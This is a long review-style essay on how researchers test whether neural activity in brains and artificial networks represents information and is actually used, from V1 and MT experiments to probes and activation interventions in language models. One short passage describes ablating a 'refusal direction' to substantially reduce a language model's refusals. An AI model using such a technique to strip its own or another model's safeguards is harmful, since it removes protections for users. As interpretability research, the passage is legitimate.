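### Orientation and number

Neurons in V1 fire most for a preferred orientation, but their firing also depends on other features, such as contrast. A moderate firing rate from one neuron could therefore mean either the preferred orientation at low contrast or a slightly different one at high contrast. Contrast raises or lowers a neuron's tuning curve without changing its preferred orientation, so a group of neurons can be invariant to contrast even when its members are not. Suppose that vertical stripes make one neuron fire five times as often as another at every contrast. The ratio then indicates the orientation, although neither rate does on its own. Pohl and colleagues report that researchers have achieved contrast-invariant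 decoding of orientation from populations of V1 neurons. It remains open whether later areas of the brain use this invariance, because how they read orientation from V1 needs further study.

Numerosity, the number of items in a collection, is a more controversial case. Parts of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, respond differently to different numbers of dots. But a cloud with more dots usually covers more area or is more crowded, so experimenters design pictures in which number, dot size and spacing vary as independently as possible. With such pictures, some neural responses still carried information about number when the density or the area covered stayed the same, which is evidence of conditional sensitivity. Some parietal responses were also invariant to whether people saw dots or digits, or to whether they saw or heard the items.

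In other experiments, responses to number were not invariant to size. In one fMRI study, the number to which a patch of cortex responded most depended on the size of the items. In another, activity in overlapping areas depended on both number and the size of the digits on the screen. These areas may represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the findings could be reconciled if neurons respond specifically to number when the task requires it and to a more general quantity otherwise. Researchers could report successful decoding of number in all these experiments, so the dispute is about what else the responses depend on.

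### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues give the name "decoder's dictum" to the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence about what a pattern of activity represents. They show that prominent researchers rely on it, and reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. If a classifier can distinguish two conditions from brain activity, the activity carries information about them.
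2. If the brain represents the conditions in that activity, there must be some way to decode them.
3. A state represents what it carries information about, provided that the information is in a format the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier reads activity much as later neurons do, so whatever it can decode is in a usable format.

They grant an informational view of representation for the sake of argument. They object that a classifier's success does not show which information it used, and so cannot show that the brain uses the same information.

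Their main example is the decoding of orientation from V1. Nobody doubts that V1 represents orientation. Neurons that prefer the same orientation lie together in columns, but a typical fMRI voxel is too coarse to resolve them. Classifiers can decode orientation anyway, and researchers disagree about why. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns for one orientation, there may be a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or the classifier may be responding to the edges of the stimulus. In each case, the classifier relies partly on an accident of how the scanner samples the cortex or how the experimenter drew the stimulus. Decoding alone would therefore have been a poor reason to believe that V1 represents orientation.

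Comparing decoding accuracy between regions does not avoid the problem. In a 2009 study, Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT and its neighbours. Yet most neurons in MT respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1, and decades of other evidence identify MT as specialised for motion. If we took the region with the highest accuracy to be the one specialised for motion, we would wrongly choose V1. Failed decoding can mislead too. Dubois and colleagues (2015) could not decode face identity from fMRI of certain areas in macaques, although recordings from single neurons show that identity strongly affects their activity.

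*The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms* (Vilarroya, 2013) cites a more extreme case from a critique by Anderson and Oates. A classifier used macaques' neural activity to distinguish stimuli that the animals could not tell apart. If this is right, the recorded neurons carried information that the animals could not use to guide their choices.

A successful decoder supports a claim of representation to the extent that it would probably have failed if the feature were not represented. Suppose decoders succeed in 95% of regions that represent a feature and in 80% of regions that only contain something correlated with it. Success then multiplies the odds of representation by 95/80, or about 1.2. If careful controls reduced the 80% to 10%, success would multiply the odds by 9.5. The strength of the argument against the dictum therefore depends on how often decoders succeed where the feature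 is not represented. Ritchie and colleagues illustrate that this happens but do not measure how often.

Their best examples also come from fMRI. A voxel measures blood supply averaged over a great many cells, and no neuron receives that signal. Later stages can receive the signals recorded from single neurons and the activations of an artificial network. The puzzle about columns therefore does not arise for probes, although the problem of the red apples still does.

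### Information in the wrong format

The retina shows why researchers restrict their decoders. Later visual areas cannot add to the information in the retina's output, so a sufficiently flexible decoder with enough data could identify objects from that output at least as well as from any later area. If any successful decoder were enough to show representation, we would have to say that the retina represents chairs and faces at least as well as the inferotemporal cortex does.

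A small example shows what it means for the format to be wrong. Suppose an eye has two light sensors, *L* and *R*, which each output 1 for bright and 0 for dark. There is an edge between them exactly when their outputs differ, so the two outputs together determine whether there is an edge, and their sensitivity to edges is 1. But no weighted sum *aL* + *bR* + *c* is positive for every edge and negative otherwise. The two kinds of edge require *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0. The two cases without an edge require *c* < 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* < 0, and adding these gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0, a contradiction.

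We can make edges linearly decodable by adding two units, one computing max(0, *L* − *R*) and the other max(0, *R* − *L*). Their sum is 1 when there is an edge and 0 when there isn't. The new units carry less information than the sensors, because when there is no edge, their outputs are the same whether both sensors were lit or both were dark. The visual system does something similar on a much larger scale. From one stage to the next, its responses tend to become more specific to an object's category and more invariant to features such as the object's orientation.

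Neuroscientists usually prefer linear decoders because a non-linear decoder might perform the later stages of processing itself, and we would wrongly attribute to the earlier activity a format that only the decoder produced. Ritchie and colleagues accept this but argue that linear decoders can also exploit differences that the brain does not use, as the orientation and motion results suggest.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

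Researchers who study language models faced the same problem with probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare probing to training a powerful image classifier on photographs. The classifier's success would not show that the camera had learned to classify images.

Their solution was the control task, which measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, the experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random. "Cat" might get label 17 wherever it occurs, and "run" label 3. The language model cannot have learned these labels, because the experimenter made them up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang then define:

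selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were considerably more selective than probes built from small neural networks with one or more hidden layers. Those networks did slightly better on the real task and much better on the random labels, so their small advantage may have come from memorising. Reducing the hidden layer from the usual several hundred units to ten improved selectivity and kept accuracy on the real task high.

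Selectivity can change how an experiment is interpreted. In ELMo, an early language model, probes identified parts of speech 0.6 percentage points more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points lower in the first layer. The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. That layer is closer to the input words, so perhaps the probes could more easily identify each word from it and use the word's usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang are right that their result only reopens the question, because a probe's ability to memorise random labels does not show that it relied on memory for the real ones. Belinkov notes that the method is also hard to extend from single words to whole sentences.

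A different control compares the trained network with one whose weights are random. In the two-sensor eye, connecting the sensors to a large enough layer of units with random weights would make edges linearly decodable without any training. Belinkov reports several studies from 2018 onwards in which probes recovered a good deal of information from random networks. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a small neural network used as a probe scored 97.1% on parts of speech from a random baseline and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 10.8 points higher for ELMo, so its probes had less access to word identity and must have relied more on something that training had produced, even though accuracy alone would suggest that training had contributed nothing.

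Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, suggest testing, as a baseline, whether a probe can recover the same property from a random network as from the trained one. If it can't, the trained network has probably done something substantial to its input, but this does not show that the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

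Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 against limiting probes to simple ones, because the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. They are right if we want to measure the amount of information, since a weak probe can only underestimate it. But researchers who restrict their probes want to know which information the network could easily use, and a powerful probe is misleading for that purpose.

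### Does linearly decodable mean usable?

The usual argument for linear decoders is that a neuron, or a unit in an artificial network, computes something like a weighted sum of its inputs. If a weighted sum recovers a feature, a single later neuron could in principle recover it too.

Li and colleagues build a similar idea into a definition of a world model. Take the taxi networks that Vafa and colleagues trained. There is a world, in which a taxi is somewhere in Manhattan. An observation function α turns the taxi's journey into the network's input, a list of directions. The early layers, *f*₁, turn the list into activations. A map *g*, such as a probe, takes these activations to a simplified description of the world, for example the intersection where the taxi is. Another map φ takes us directly from the world to the same description. The activations contain a world model if both routes arrive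 at the same place for every state *w* of the world:

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

The definition would be trivial to meet without restrictions on the maps, because we could choose any *g*, however complicated, and define φ as whatever resulted. Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher specifies in advance. *g* is usually linear. For φ, which starts from the real world, they may have to settle for a description that people can understand. Even a single unit can meet the definition. The activation of one unit, found in 2017 in a network that predicted the text of product reviews, indicated whether the reviewer was pleased.

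Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input. In a city with a perfectly regular grid, a taxi's east–west position is its starting position plus the number of moves east minus the number west. This is already a weighted sum of the input, so finding the position in the activations would not show that the network had learned anything. Streets of varying lengths and angles make the test more informative. Similarly, statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Li and colleagues therefore say that the linear maps of the world found inside language models in 2023 may not be learned in their sense.

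A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the input or the output. The output condition matters because we would expect a network trained to judge whether reviews are favourable to have that information in its middle layers.

A network can meet all of these conditions without using the model. In an example from Li and colleagues, the activations have two parts, and the later layers read only the part that doesn't contain the world model. They think something like this could easily happen in practice. A linear map from thousands of activations is powerful, and it would not be surprising if one picked out some simple aspect of the world that the network ignored. They therefore define a separate condition for a "causal" world model, which researchers usually test by intervening on activations.

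A system can also use information that a linear probe misses if its next stage is not linear, as in most artificial networks. Edges were not linearly decodable from the two sensors, yet the next units extracted them. The assumption can also overstate what the brain is able to decode. The experimenter's classifier gets input from every recorded neuron and learns its weights from labelled examples, whereas a real neuron needs the right connections and must have acquired suitable weights in some other way. Linear decodability is therefore a reasonable guide to which information would be easy to use, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for use.

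### Errors and response times

Decoding is more persuasive when it also predicts what the subject does. In an fMRI study by Williams and colleagues (2007), people judged the shapes of objects. Several visual areas contained information about shape category. In the lateral occipital cortex, an area that responds to objects, the experimenters could decode the category when people answered correctly but not when they erred. In earlier visual areas, decoding did not differ in this way between correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that the judgements depended on the lateral occipital cortex and not on the equally decodable patterns in earlier areas.

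Ritchie and colleagues welcome such results but don't think a correlation with behaviour is enough. Activity in an early area might influence later processing, and so predict behaviour, without being in a format that the brain can read as shape or category. They give more weight to cases where the arrangement of the activity patterns predicts behaviour in detail. A linear classifier draws a boundary between, say, the patterns for animals and the patterns for other objects. According to a standard theory of perceptual decisions, evidence close to the boundary is weak, and people should respond more slowly to it. In two studies that Ritchie worked on, the patterns closest to the boundary belonged to the objects that people took longest to categorise. The classifier had learned only the categories, so fitting it would not automatically produce this relation. Ritchie and colleagues find it implausible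 that the information was in an unusable format, because the format is what predicts the response times. But they do not claim that these studies are enough to show representation.

Similarity analysis can provide evidence of the same kind. Sha and colleagues (2015) asked people how similar various animals and objects were, and compared the answers with the similarity of the corresponding brain activity. Where the two agreed, a single dimension from less to more animate best described the activity, and a sharp division between living and non-living things fitted less well. Decoding the two categories would have succeeded in either case, so it would not have revealed the gradual arrangement.

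These findings largely resolve the worry about format, but not the worry about red apples. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, considers whether the visual system represents how heavy things are. A person might judge weight by noticing that one object looks like rock and another like paper. A classifier could then decode weight from activity that represents only texture, and its accuracy would rise and fall with the person's own. Response times could also fit this pattern, since an object with an ambiguous texture would lie near the classifier's boundary and take longer to judge. Brooke-Wilson suggests looking for expectations that a representation of weight should produce, such as how deeply a falling object will dent a pillow. If an experimenter could decode both the weight and the expected dent, texture alone would be a less likely explanation.

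He also warns against requiring a link to behaviour. Vision may go through intermediate steps that never become available for decisions, such as registering an object's apparent size before the brain corrects for distance. An experimenter who insisted on predicting choices or response times would miss these steps.

Errors are most informative when the stimulus stays the same. Pohl and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys reported an orientation although the picture contained none. The activity of single V1 neurons predicted the reports better than chance, which the stimulus cannot explain. This suggests that random fluctuations in V1 caused the reports. But later areas also send signals back to early visual areas, and in a study of human decisions, such signals reflected the person's choice. The decision may therefore have partly caused the V1 activity. Observation alone cannot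 rule this out, nor can it rule out that an unrecorded area influenced both the neurons and the report, so neuroscientists also change neural activity directly.

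## How is it shown that a brain uses the information?

To show that a brain uses the information in some neural activity, neuroscientists change the activity while keeping the stimulus the same, and check whether behaviour changes as expected if the brain uses that information. Recordings alone cannot show this, because a brain uses information only if the information has a causal effect on what the brain does.

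Pohl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity from the neurons that represent ripeness might spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. Another area might merely monitor what the person is doing. Activity in either area could help an experimenter predict what the person will do, but the person would make the same decision without it.

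### Predicting choices

Suppose a monkey watches dots that move left on half the trials and right on the other half, and it reports the direction correctly on 80% of trials. An experimenter finds a neural signal that also indicates the correct direction on 80% of trials. The monkey might be using this signal. It might instead be using another brain area, either one whose errors are independent of the signal's or one whose activity the signal merely copies.

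| What the monkey follows | Choices that match the signal | Correct choices when the signal is right | Correct choices when the signal is wrong | Effect of reversing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded signal | 100% | 100% | 0% | Choices reverse |
| Another area with independent mistakes | 68% | 80% | 80% | None |
| Another area, which the signal copies | 100% | 100% | 0% | None |

If the other area makes independent mistakes, the signal still predicts 68% of choices, because both the signal and the choices depend on the dots. The experimenter can remove this influence by comparing only trials with the same stimulus. On trials with leftward dots, for example, the monkey would choose left 80% of the time whatever the signal indicated. But such comparisons can't distinguish a signal that the monkey follows from a perfect copy of that signal.

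The usual measure for trials with the same stimulus is choice probability. It is the chance that a neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where it chose the opposite direction. Suppose the neuron fired 20 and 24 times on two preferred-direction trials, and 18 and 22 times on two opposite-direction trials. The preferred-direction trial has the higher count in three of the four possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.75. A neuron unrelated to the choice would have a choice probability of 0.5.

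An ambiguous stimulus serves the same purpose. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bradley and others showed monkeys a flat moving image of a transparent, rotating cylinder. The image fits rotation in either direction equally well, and the direction the viewer sees switches between the two. Activity in the middle temporal area (MT), the motion area described earlier, predicted which rotation the monkeys reported.

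Another measure, intersection information, estimates how much information the stimulus, the neural response and the choice have in common. A response can carry information about the stimulus and about the choice without the two being related. For example, how fast a group of neurons fires might indicate the direction of the dots, while when they fire indicates the monkey's habit of favouring the left target. If the monkey was only following its habit, none of the information about the dots went into its choice. High intersection information is better evidence of use, but neurons that perfectly copied the activity of the ones the brain uses would score just as high, so the experimenter still has to intervene.

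### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

Salzman, Britten and Newsome reported the best-known intervention of this kind in 1990. Newsome, Britten and colleagues describe it alongside their other work on MT in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (1990). Each monkey kept its eyes on a central point while dots moved in a patch elsewhere on the screen. On the easiest trials all the dots moved together, and on harder ones only some did while the rest jumped randomly. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right.

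Neurons in MT that respond most strongly to the same direction of motion, their preferred direction, lie together in columns. The experimenters lowered an electrode into a column and placed the dots where its neurons would respond to them. The dots moved either in the neurons' preferred direction or in the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were visible. If a monkey relied on these neurons to judge the dots' direction, the current should make it report the preferred direction more often.

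The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. In one experiment the effect matched that of moving an extra 7.7% of the dots that way, and in another, an extra 20.1%. If the current had only disturbed the monkey's judgement, it should have pushed choices away from the preferred direction about as often as towards it. The consistency is therefore strong evidence that the current worked through the information the neurons carried.

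This conclusion assumes that the current affected the intended neurons and not much else. Newsome and colleagues concede that in some experiments it almost certainly reached other columns. But in one case they biased a monkey's choices in opposite directions by stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, which a widely spreading current could hardly have done. When they placed the dots in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. They also considered whether the current simply moved the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights, which is unlikely because the eye movement that reported the preferred direction varied widely from site to site.

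Whether the activity was natural is harder to judge. Two hundred pulses a second, delivered to a whole cluster at once, do not reproduce the way these neurons respond to moving dots. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that experimenters stimulate while the animal is also looking at something because the artificial signal should then combine with the visual one, which could give a more natural pattern than current alone. This is a reasonable expectation, but stimulation still shows only that a signal from MT can influence later areas. An unusually strong signal might do so even if MT's normal signals have little effect on them.

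Many MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction. In a later study, *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, experimenters applied current to 102 sites while monkeys judged direction alone. The effect on their judgements depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were tuned to depth, although depth was irrelevant to the task. Neurons that carry information about direction therefore do not all contribute equally to judgements of direction.

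*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* describes an experiment with the rotating cylinder, whose front and back surfaces move in opposite directions. A signal for "rightward" at every depth, or for "near" in every direction, should therefore not favour either rotation. Only a combined signal, such as "rightward and near", should change which way the cylinder seems to turn. The experimenters concluded that neurons coding such combinations have a causal role in resolving the ambiguity about the direction of rotation. This result links the information to behaviour more closely than a general bias towards rightward choices would.

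### Silencing MT and LIP

Experimenters can remove neural activity to test whether an animal needs it for a task. Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT in one hemisphere of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction on the affected side of its visual field. It judged motion normally on the other side, and it could still tell the orientation of faint stripes on the affected side. So the damage had not just made the monkey tired or partly blind.

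With daily practice, the monkey recovered completely within a week. In another monkey, the experimenters destroyed all of MT in one hemisphere, and the impairment was permanent, though milder than in the first week. Other pathways must have partly compensated. An experimenter who tested the first monkey only after its recovery would have found no impairment, and might have wrongly concluded that it had never used the damaged neurons.

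In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) take the recordings, stimulation and inactivation together as evidence that later processing uses MT's information about motion. Together, these results are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Newsome and colleagues themselves point out that damage to MT might have harmed performance only because MT supplies general excitation to another area, which carries the real motion signals. But general excitation would not explain why stimulating a column in MT biases judgements towards the direction its neurons prefer.

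*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) used a similar task to compare MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. While a monkey watches the dots, firing in LIP gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is stronger. The neurons seem to add up evidence for a decision. In recordings from two monkeys, the average choice probability was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. Judging by these correlations, LIP should matter more to the decision.

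Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons but spares the fibres that pass through the area. They checked with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to direction | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

The drug had clearly reached LIP, because it changed behaviour in a different task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered locations, they chose the one on the affected side less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that silencing LIP could have reduced sensitivity to direction by up to about 9% without the experiment detecting it. LIP could therefore make a small contribution to judging direction, but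 not one comparable to MT's.

The result does not prove that an intact brain makes no use of LIP, because other areas might have taken over. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no gradual recovery within or across sessions. They also ran six sessions with both response targets on the same side of the visual field, to make it harder for the other hemisphere to compensate. Performance still did not clearly change.

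Other experiments have found effects. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. Katz and colleagues reply that current can activate connected areas, so the effect may have arisen elsewhere. The paper *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* is harder to reconcile with their results. The experimenters mapped the full extent of the relevant neurons in one hemisphere before inactivating LIP in monkeys that judged either motion or the order of two flashes. Inactivation impaired decisions, but the monkeys compensated on two time scales. Monkeys can evidently make such decisions well while part of LIP is silent. It remains unclear whether they normally rely on LIP, and an experiment that measures only average performance may not settle the question.

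Brain activity that doesn't affect the current choice may still be used in other ways. Baker and colleagues count delayed effects as use, for instance when an internal state changes what the animal remembers. LIP activity could help a monkey learn from its choices without affecting the current one.

### Choice signals without influence

If LIP contributes so little, its activity must predict choices for some other reason. Katz and colleagues suggest that the signals may be feedback from areas that make the decision, or a by-product of long training. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* draws on recordings from two other areas that process motion, and similarly attributes some choice probabilities to signals from higher areas.

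Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found a way to observe choice signals that cannot influence the choice through the recorded neurons. An electrode in the brain picks up the firing of single cells and also the local field potential, a fluctuating voltage that comes from many cells and partly reflects the input they receive. The local field potential therefore persists when muscimol stops the cells from firing. Hou and colleagues recorded it in four macaques before and after silencing either MT or V4, an area that responds to form.

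Fluctuations between 30 and 70 cycles a second predicted choices about equally well before and after the cells were silenced, with choice probabilities of 0.526 and 0.521. The silenced cells could not pass anything on, so their output cannot explain the remaining correlation. At 70 to 150 cycles a second, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, or chance level. Hou and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the faster fluctuations reflect signals that contribute to decisions.

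The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Fast fluctuations closely follow the firing of nearby cells. If feedback from a decision elsewhere had made those cells fire, muscimol would have removed this signal too, even though the signal had no influence on the choice. The correlations are also very small, and a field potential is not the same as the firing that carries information to other areas. Still, the experiment shows that signals in a visual area can predict a choice without causing it, even when the animal needs that area for the task.

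### Lesions in a microprocessor

A lesion can also mislead when it does affect behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, detailed enough to run classic video games, and treated three games as the chip's behaviours.

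In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Some removals stopped only one game. The transistors perform elementary operations, such as part of an addition, which all programs can use, so they are not specialised for any game. A neuroscientist who saw this pattern in a brain might still conclude that the missing part was specialised for the behaviour that stopped.

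Damage to a circuit can stop one game and spare another even if the circuit carries no information about which game is running. Suppose a damaged circuit adds binary numbers correctly except that it never carries a 1 out of the rightmost column. It still gets 4 + 2 right, because 100 + 010 = 110 requires no carrying, but it gives 2 instead of 4 for 3 + 1, because 11 + 01 comes out as 10. A game that needs the second sum to start will fail, and a game that needs only the first will run normally.

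The comparison between the chip and a brain is limited because a brain lesion usually removes thousands of neurons, and the remaining ones may compensate, whereas the chip cannot reorganise itself. The study also does not measure how often neuroscientists make this mistake. But it shows that even a perfectly precise lesion with a perfectly selective effect does not identify the information involved. To identify that information, the experimenter needs to know how the part behaves when intact and to predict what kind of error changing it should cause.

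Lesions can also support a true conclusion that explains very little. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about research methods, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that were hit with a hammer. She selects the few that have trouble only with their displays and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

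### Reactivated memory traces

Researchers studying memory can pick out neurons by what happened to the animal while they were active. In a mouse, an active neuron switches on a gene called *c-fos*. *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes how Liu and colleagues used this gene to label neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while the mouse learned to fear a place. The labelled neurons produced a light-sensitive protein, and shining light on them later made the mouse show fear again.

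This result leaves open what the neurons contributed. They might have carried a memory of the place, or the light might have triggered fear more directly. Ramirez and colleagues (2013) designed a more informative experiment, which *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes. It had four steps:

1. The mice explored a harmless box, A, while the neurons that became active acquired the light-sensitive protein.
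2. The experimenters gave the mice a drug that prevented further labelling.
3. They put the mice in a different box, B, and gave them electric shocks while using light to reactivate the neurons labelled in A.
4. They returned the mice to A, and also tested them in a new box, C.

The mice froze, a sign of fear, when they were back in A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them. They froze little in C, so they had not become afraid of every box. A was harmless when the experimenters labelled the neurons there, so those neurons could not have been carrying fear at the time. In the final test, the box itself set off the freezing. The most natural explanation is that the light brought back some record of A during the shocks, and the mice associated this record with the shock.

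It is uncertain how closely the artificial activity resembles remembering. The experimenters reactivate all the labelled cells in one region together, whereas natural recall involves several regions and has its own timing. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* compares experiments that stimulate part of the hippocampus with others that activate labelled cells throughout the brain. Both kinds produce similar behaviour, but it is unclear whether either recreates the content of a natural memory. Freezing is too simple a response to show this, since a mouse could freeze just as much if it recalled only the smell of the box as if it recalled the whole box.

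The evidence also comes from a narrow range of situations. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), the main principles of this research still come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories.

### Stimulating place cells

Labelling neurons by when they were active does not show which features of the situation each one responds to. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues therefore recorded the neurons first and used their responses to choose which ones to stimulate.

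One test used place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. The fields of many cells together cover the whole environment, and their arrangement is largely new in a different environment. During rest, place cells sometimes fire again in the order in which the animal passed through their fields, and researchers have linked this replay to memory. These properties make place cells a good candidate for the cognitive map that Tolman inferred from behaviour. But most of the evidence was correlational, so it did not show that animals use place cells to find their way.

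In the experiment, a mouse with its head held still ran along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To earn sugar water, it had to stop in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial. Mice got 61% of trials right on average.

 Mice got 61% of trials right on average.

The experimenters used a microscope to watch about 600 neurons per session, of which about 140 had place fields on the track. From these they selected either cells with fields in the reward zone or cells with fields near the start. Later in the session, they used light to activate the selected cells whenever the mouse reached the middle of the track. On average, only about 14 of the selected cells responded.

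Activating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track, where there was nothing to drink. The effect appeared across 12 sessions with eight mice and tended to be larger when more of the selected cells responded. Licking did not increase when the experimenters activated start-zone cells, or a larger number of cells without place fields, so general excitation of the hippocampus cannot easily explain the result.

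Activating the start-zone cells made the mice run past the reward zone more often than in sessions with reward-zone stimulation. We would expect this error if the mice were using the cells' information about place, because a mouse whose brain indicated that it was still near the start would have reason to keep running.

Robinson and colleagues checked which cells they had stimulated more directly than an experimenter with an electrode usually can. Among the cells they could see, the light activated about 14 place cells from the group they had selected and about one from the group they had not. It probably also activated some cells above or below the microscope's field of view. The responses were on average weaker than the cells' natural responses, so the effect did not depend on unnaturally strong activity. But the light activated the cells in five clusters, one after another, in an order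 set by their positions in the tissue. A mouse running through the place fields would not produce that sequence.

The experiment is good evidence that mice use the activity of these cells, but it does not establish exactly what information that activity carries. In the reward zone, the mouse was in a particular place, expected sugar water and was about to lick. Cells that indicated any of these could have produced the extra licking. The overshooting fits better with cells that indicate place, though that test was smaller and less direct. Moving the reward to another part of the track would help distinguish these possibilities, because cells that indicate place should keep their old fields, while the fields of cells that indicate an expected reward should move with the reward.

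## How are causal tests run on artificial networks?

Researchers test an artificial network by changing some of its activations partway through a computation and letting the later layers run as usual. If the network uses the information in those activations, the output should change in a predictable way. The reasoning is the same as in the experiments on MT and place cells, but researchers have far more control. They can read every activation, replace any of them with any number, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. They also avoid two problems of brain experiments, where current can spread to neighbouring cells and the brain can recover overnight.

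It is hard to know which activations to change, because a layer of a language model can have thousands of units, and information about a single feature is usually spread across many of them. The experimenter therefore needs a hypothesis about which pattern of activations carries the information. Much of the dispute about these tests is over how freely she may choose that pattern.

### Removing, adding and swapping

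We can write the activations of one layer as a vector *h*, with one number for each unit. The weights of a linear probe for some feature form another such vector, *v*, which defines a direction in the space of possible activations. If we scale *v* to length 1, the weighted sum *h*·*v* measures how far the activations lie along that direction. An experimenter can change this amount without changing the rest of the activity.

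For a layer with two units, let *h* = (5, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The amount is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. In the last row of the table, *g* is the same layer's activations on a different input, where the amount is −1.

| Change | Formula | New activations | New amount along *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Add 2 units of it | *h* + 2*v* | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
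| Swap in the other input's amount | *h* + (*g*·*v* − *h*·*v*)*v* | (2.6, −3.2) | −1 |

Researchers can remove a direction (ablation) to test whether the network needs it, or add it (steering) to test whether more of it is enough to change the output. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a direction that Arditi and colleagues linked to a language model's refusals. Removing it substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but refusal rate is a coarse measure. The direction might carry information about whether a request is harmful, or it might act more like a switch for refusing.

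Swapping activations between runs allows a more specific prediction. In an example from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, followed by "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The experimenter also runs a version in which Juana does the giving. From that run, she copies the activations she thinks encode the giver and puts them into the first run. If she is right, the model should now continue with "Kristi".

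A swap is informative only when it changes one part of the network's activity and leaves the rest in place. If the researcher copied a whole layer, the output would change to that of the second sentence whatever the layer encoded, because the later layers would receive no other input.

### The Othello network

The best-known causal test of this kind used Othello, a two-player board game with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colour of every disc.

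In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the list of squares played in each game, without the rules, the board or any indication of which squares were adjacent. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the experimenters chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

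They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20% on the trained network and about 27% on an untrained one. Probes with one hidden layer got the error rate on the trained network down to 1.7%. Such a probe might have computed the board itself, but on the untrained network its error rate was at least 25%, little better than a linear probe's. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to recover from the activations.

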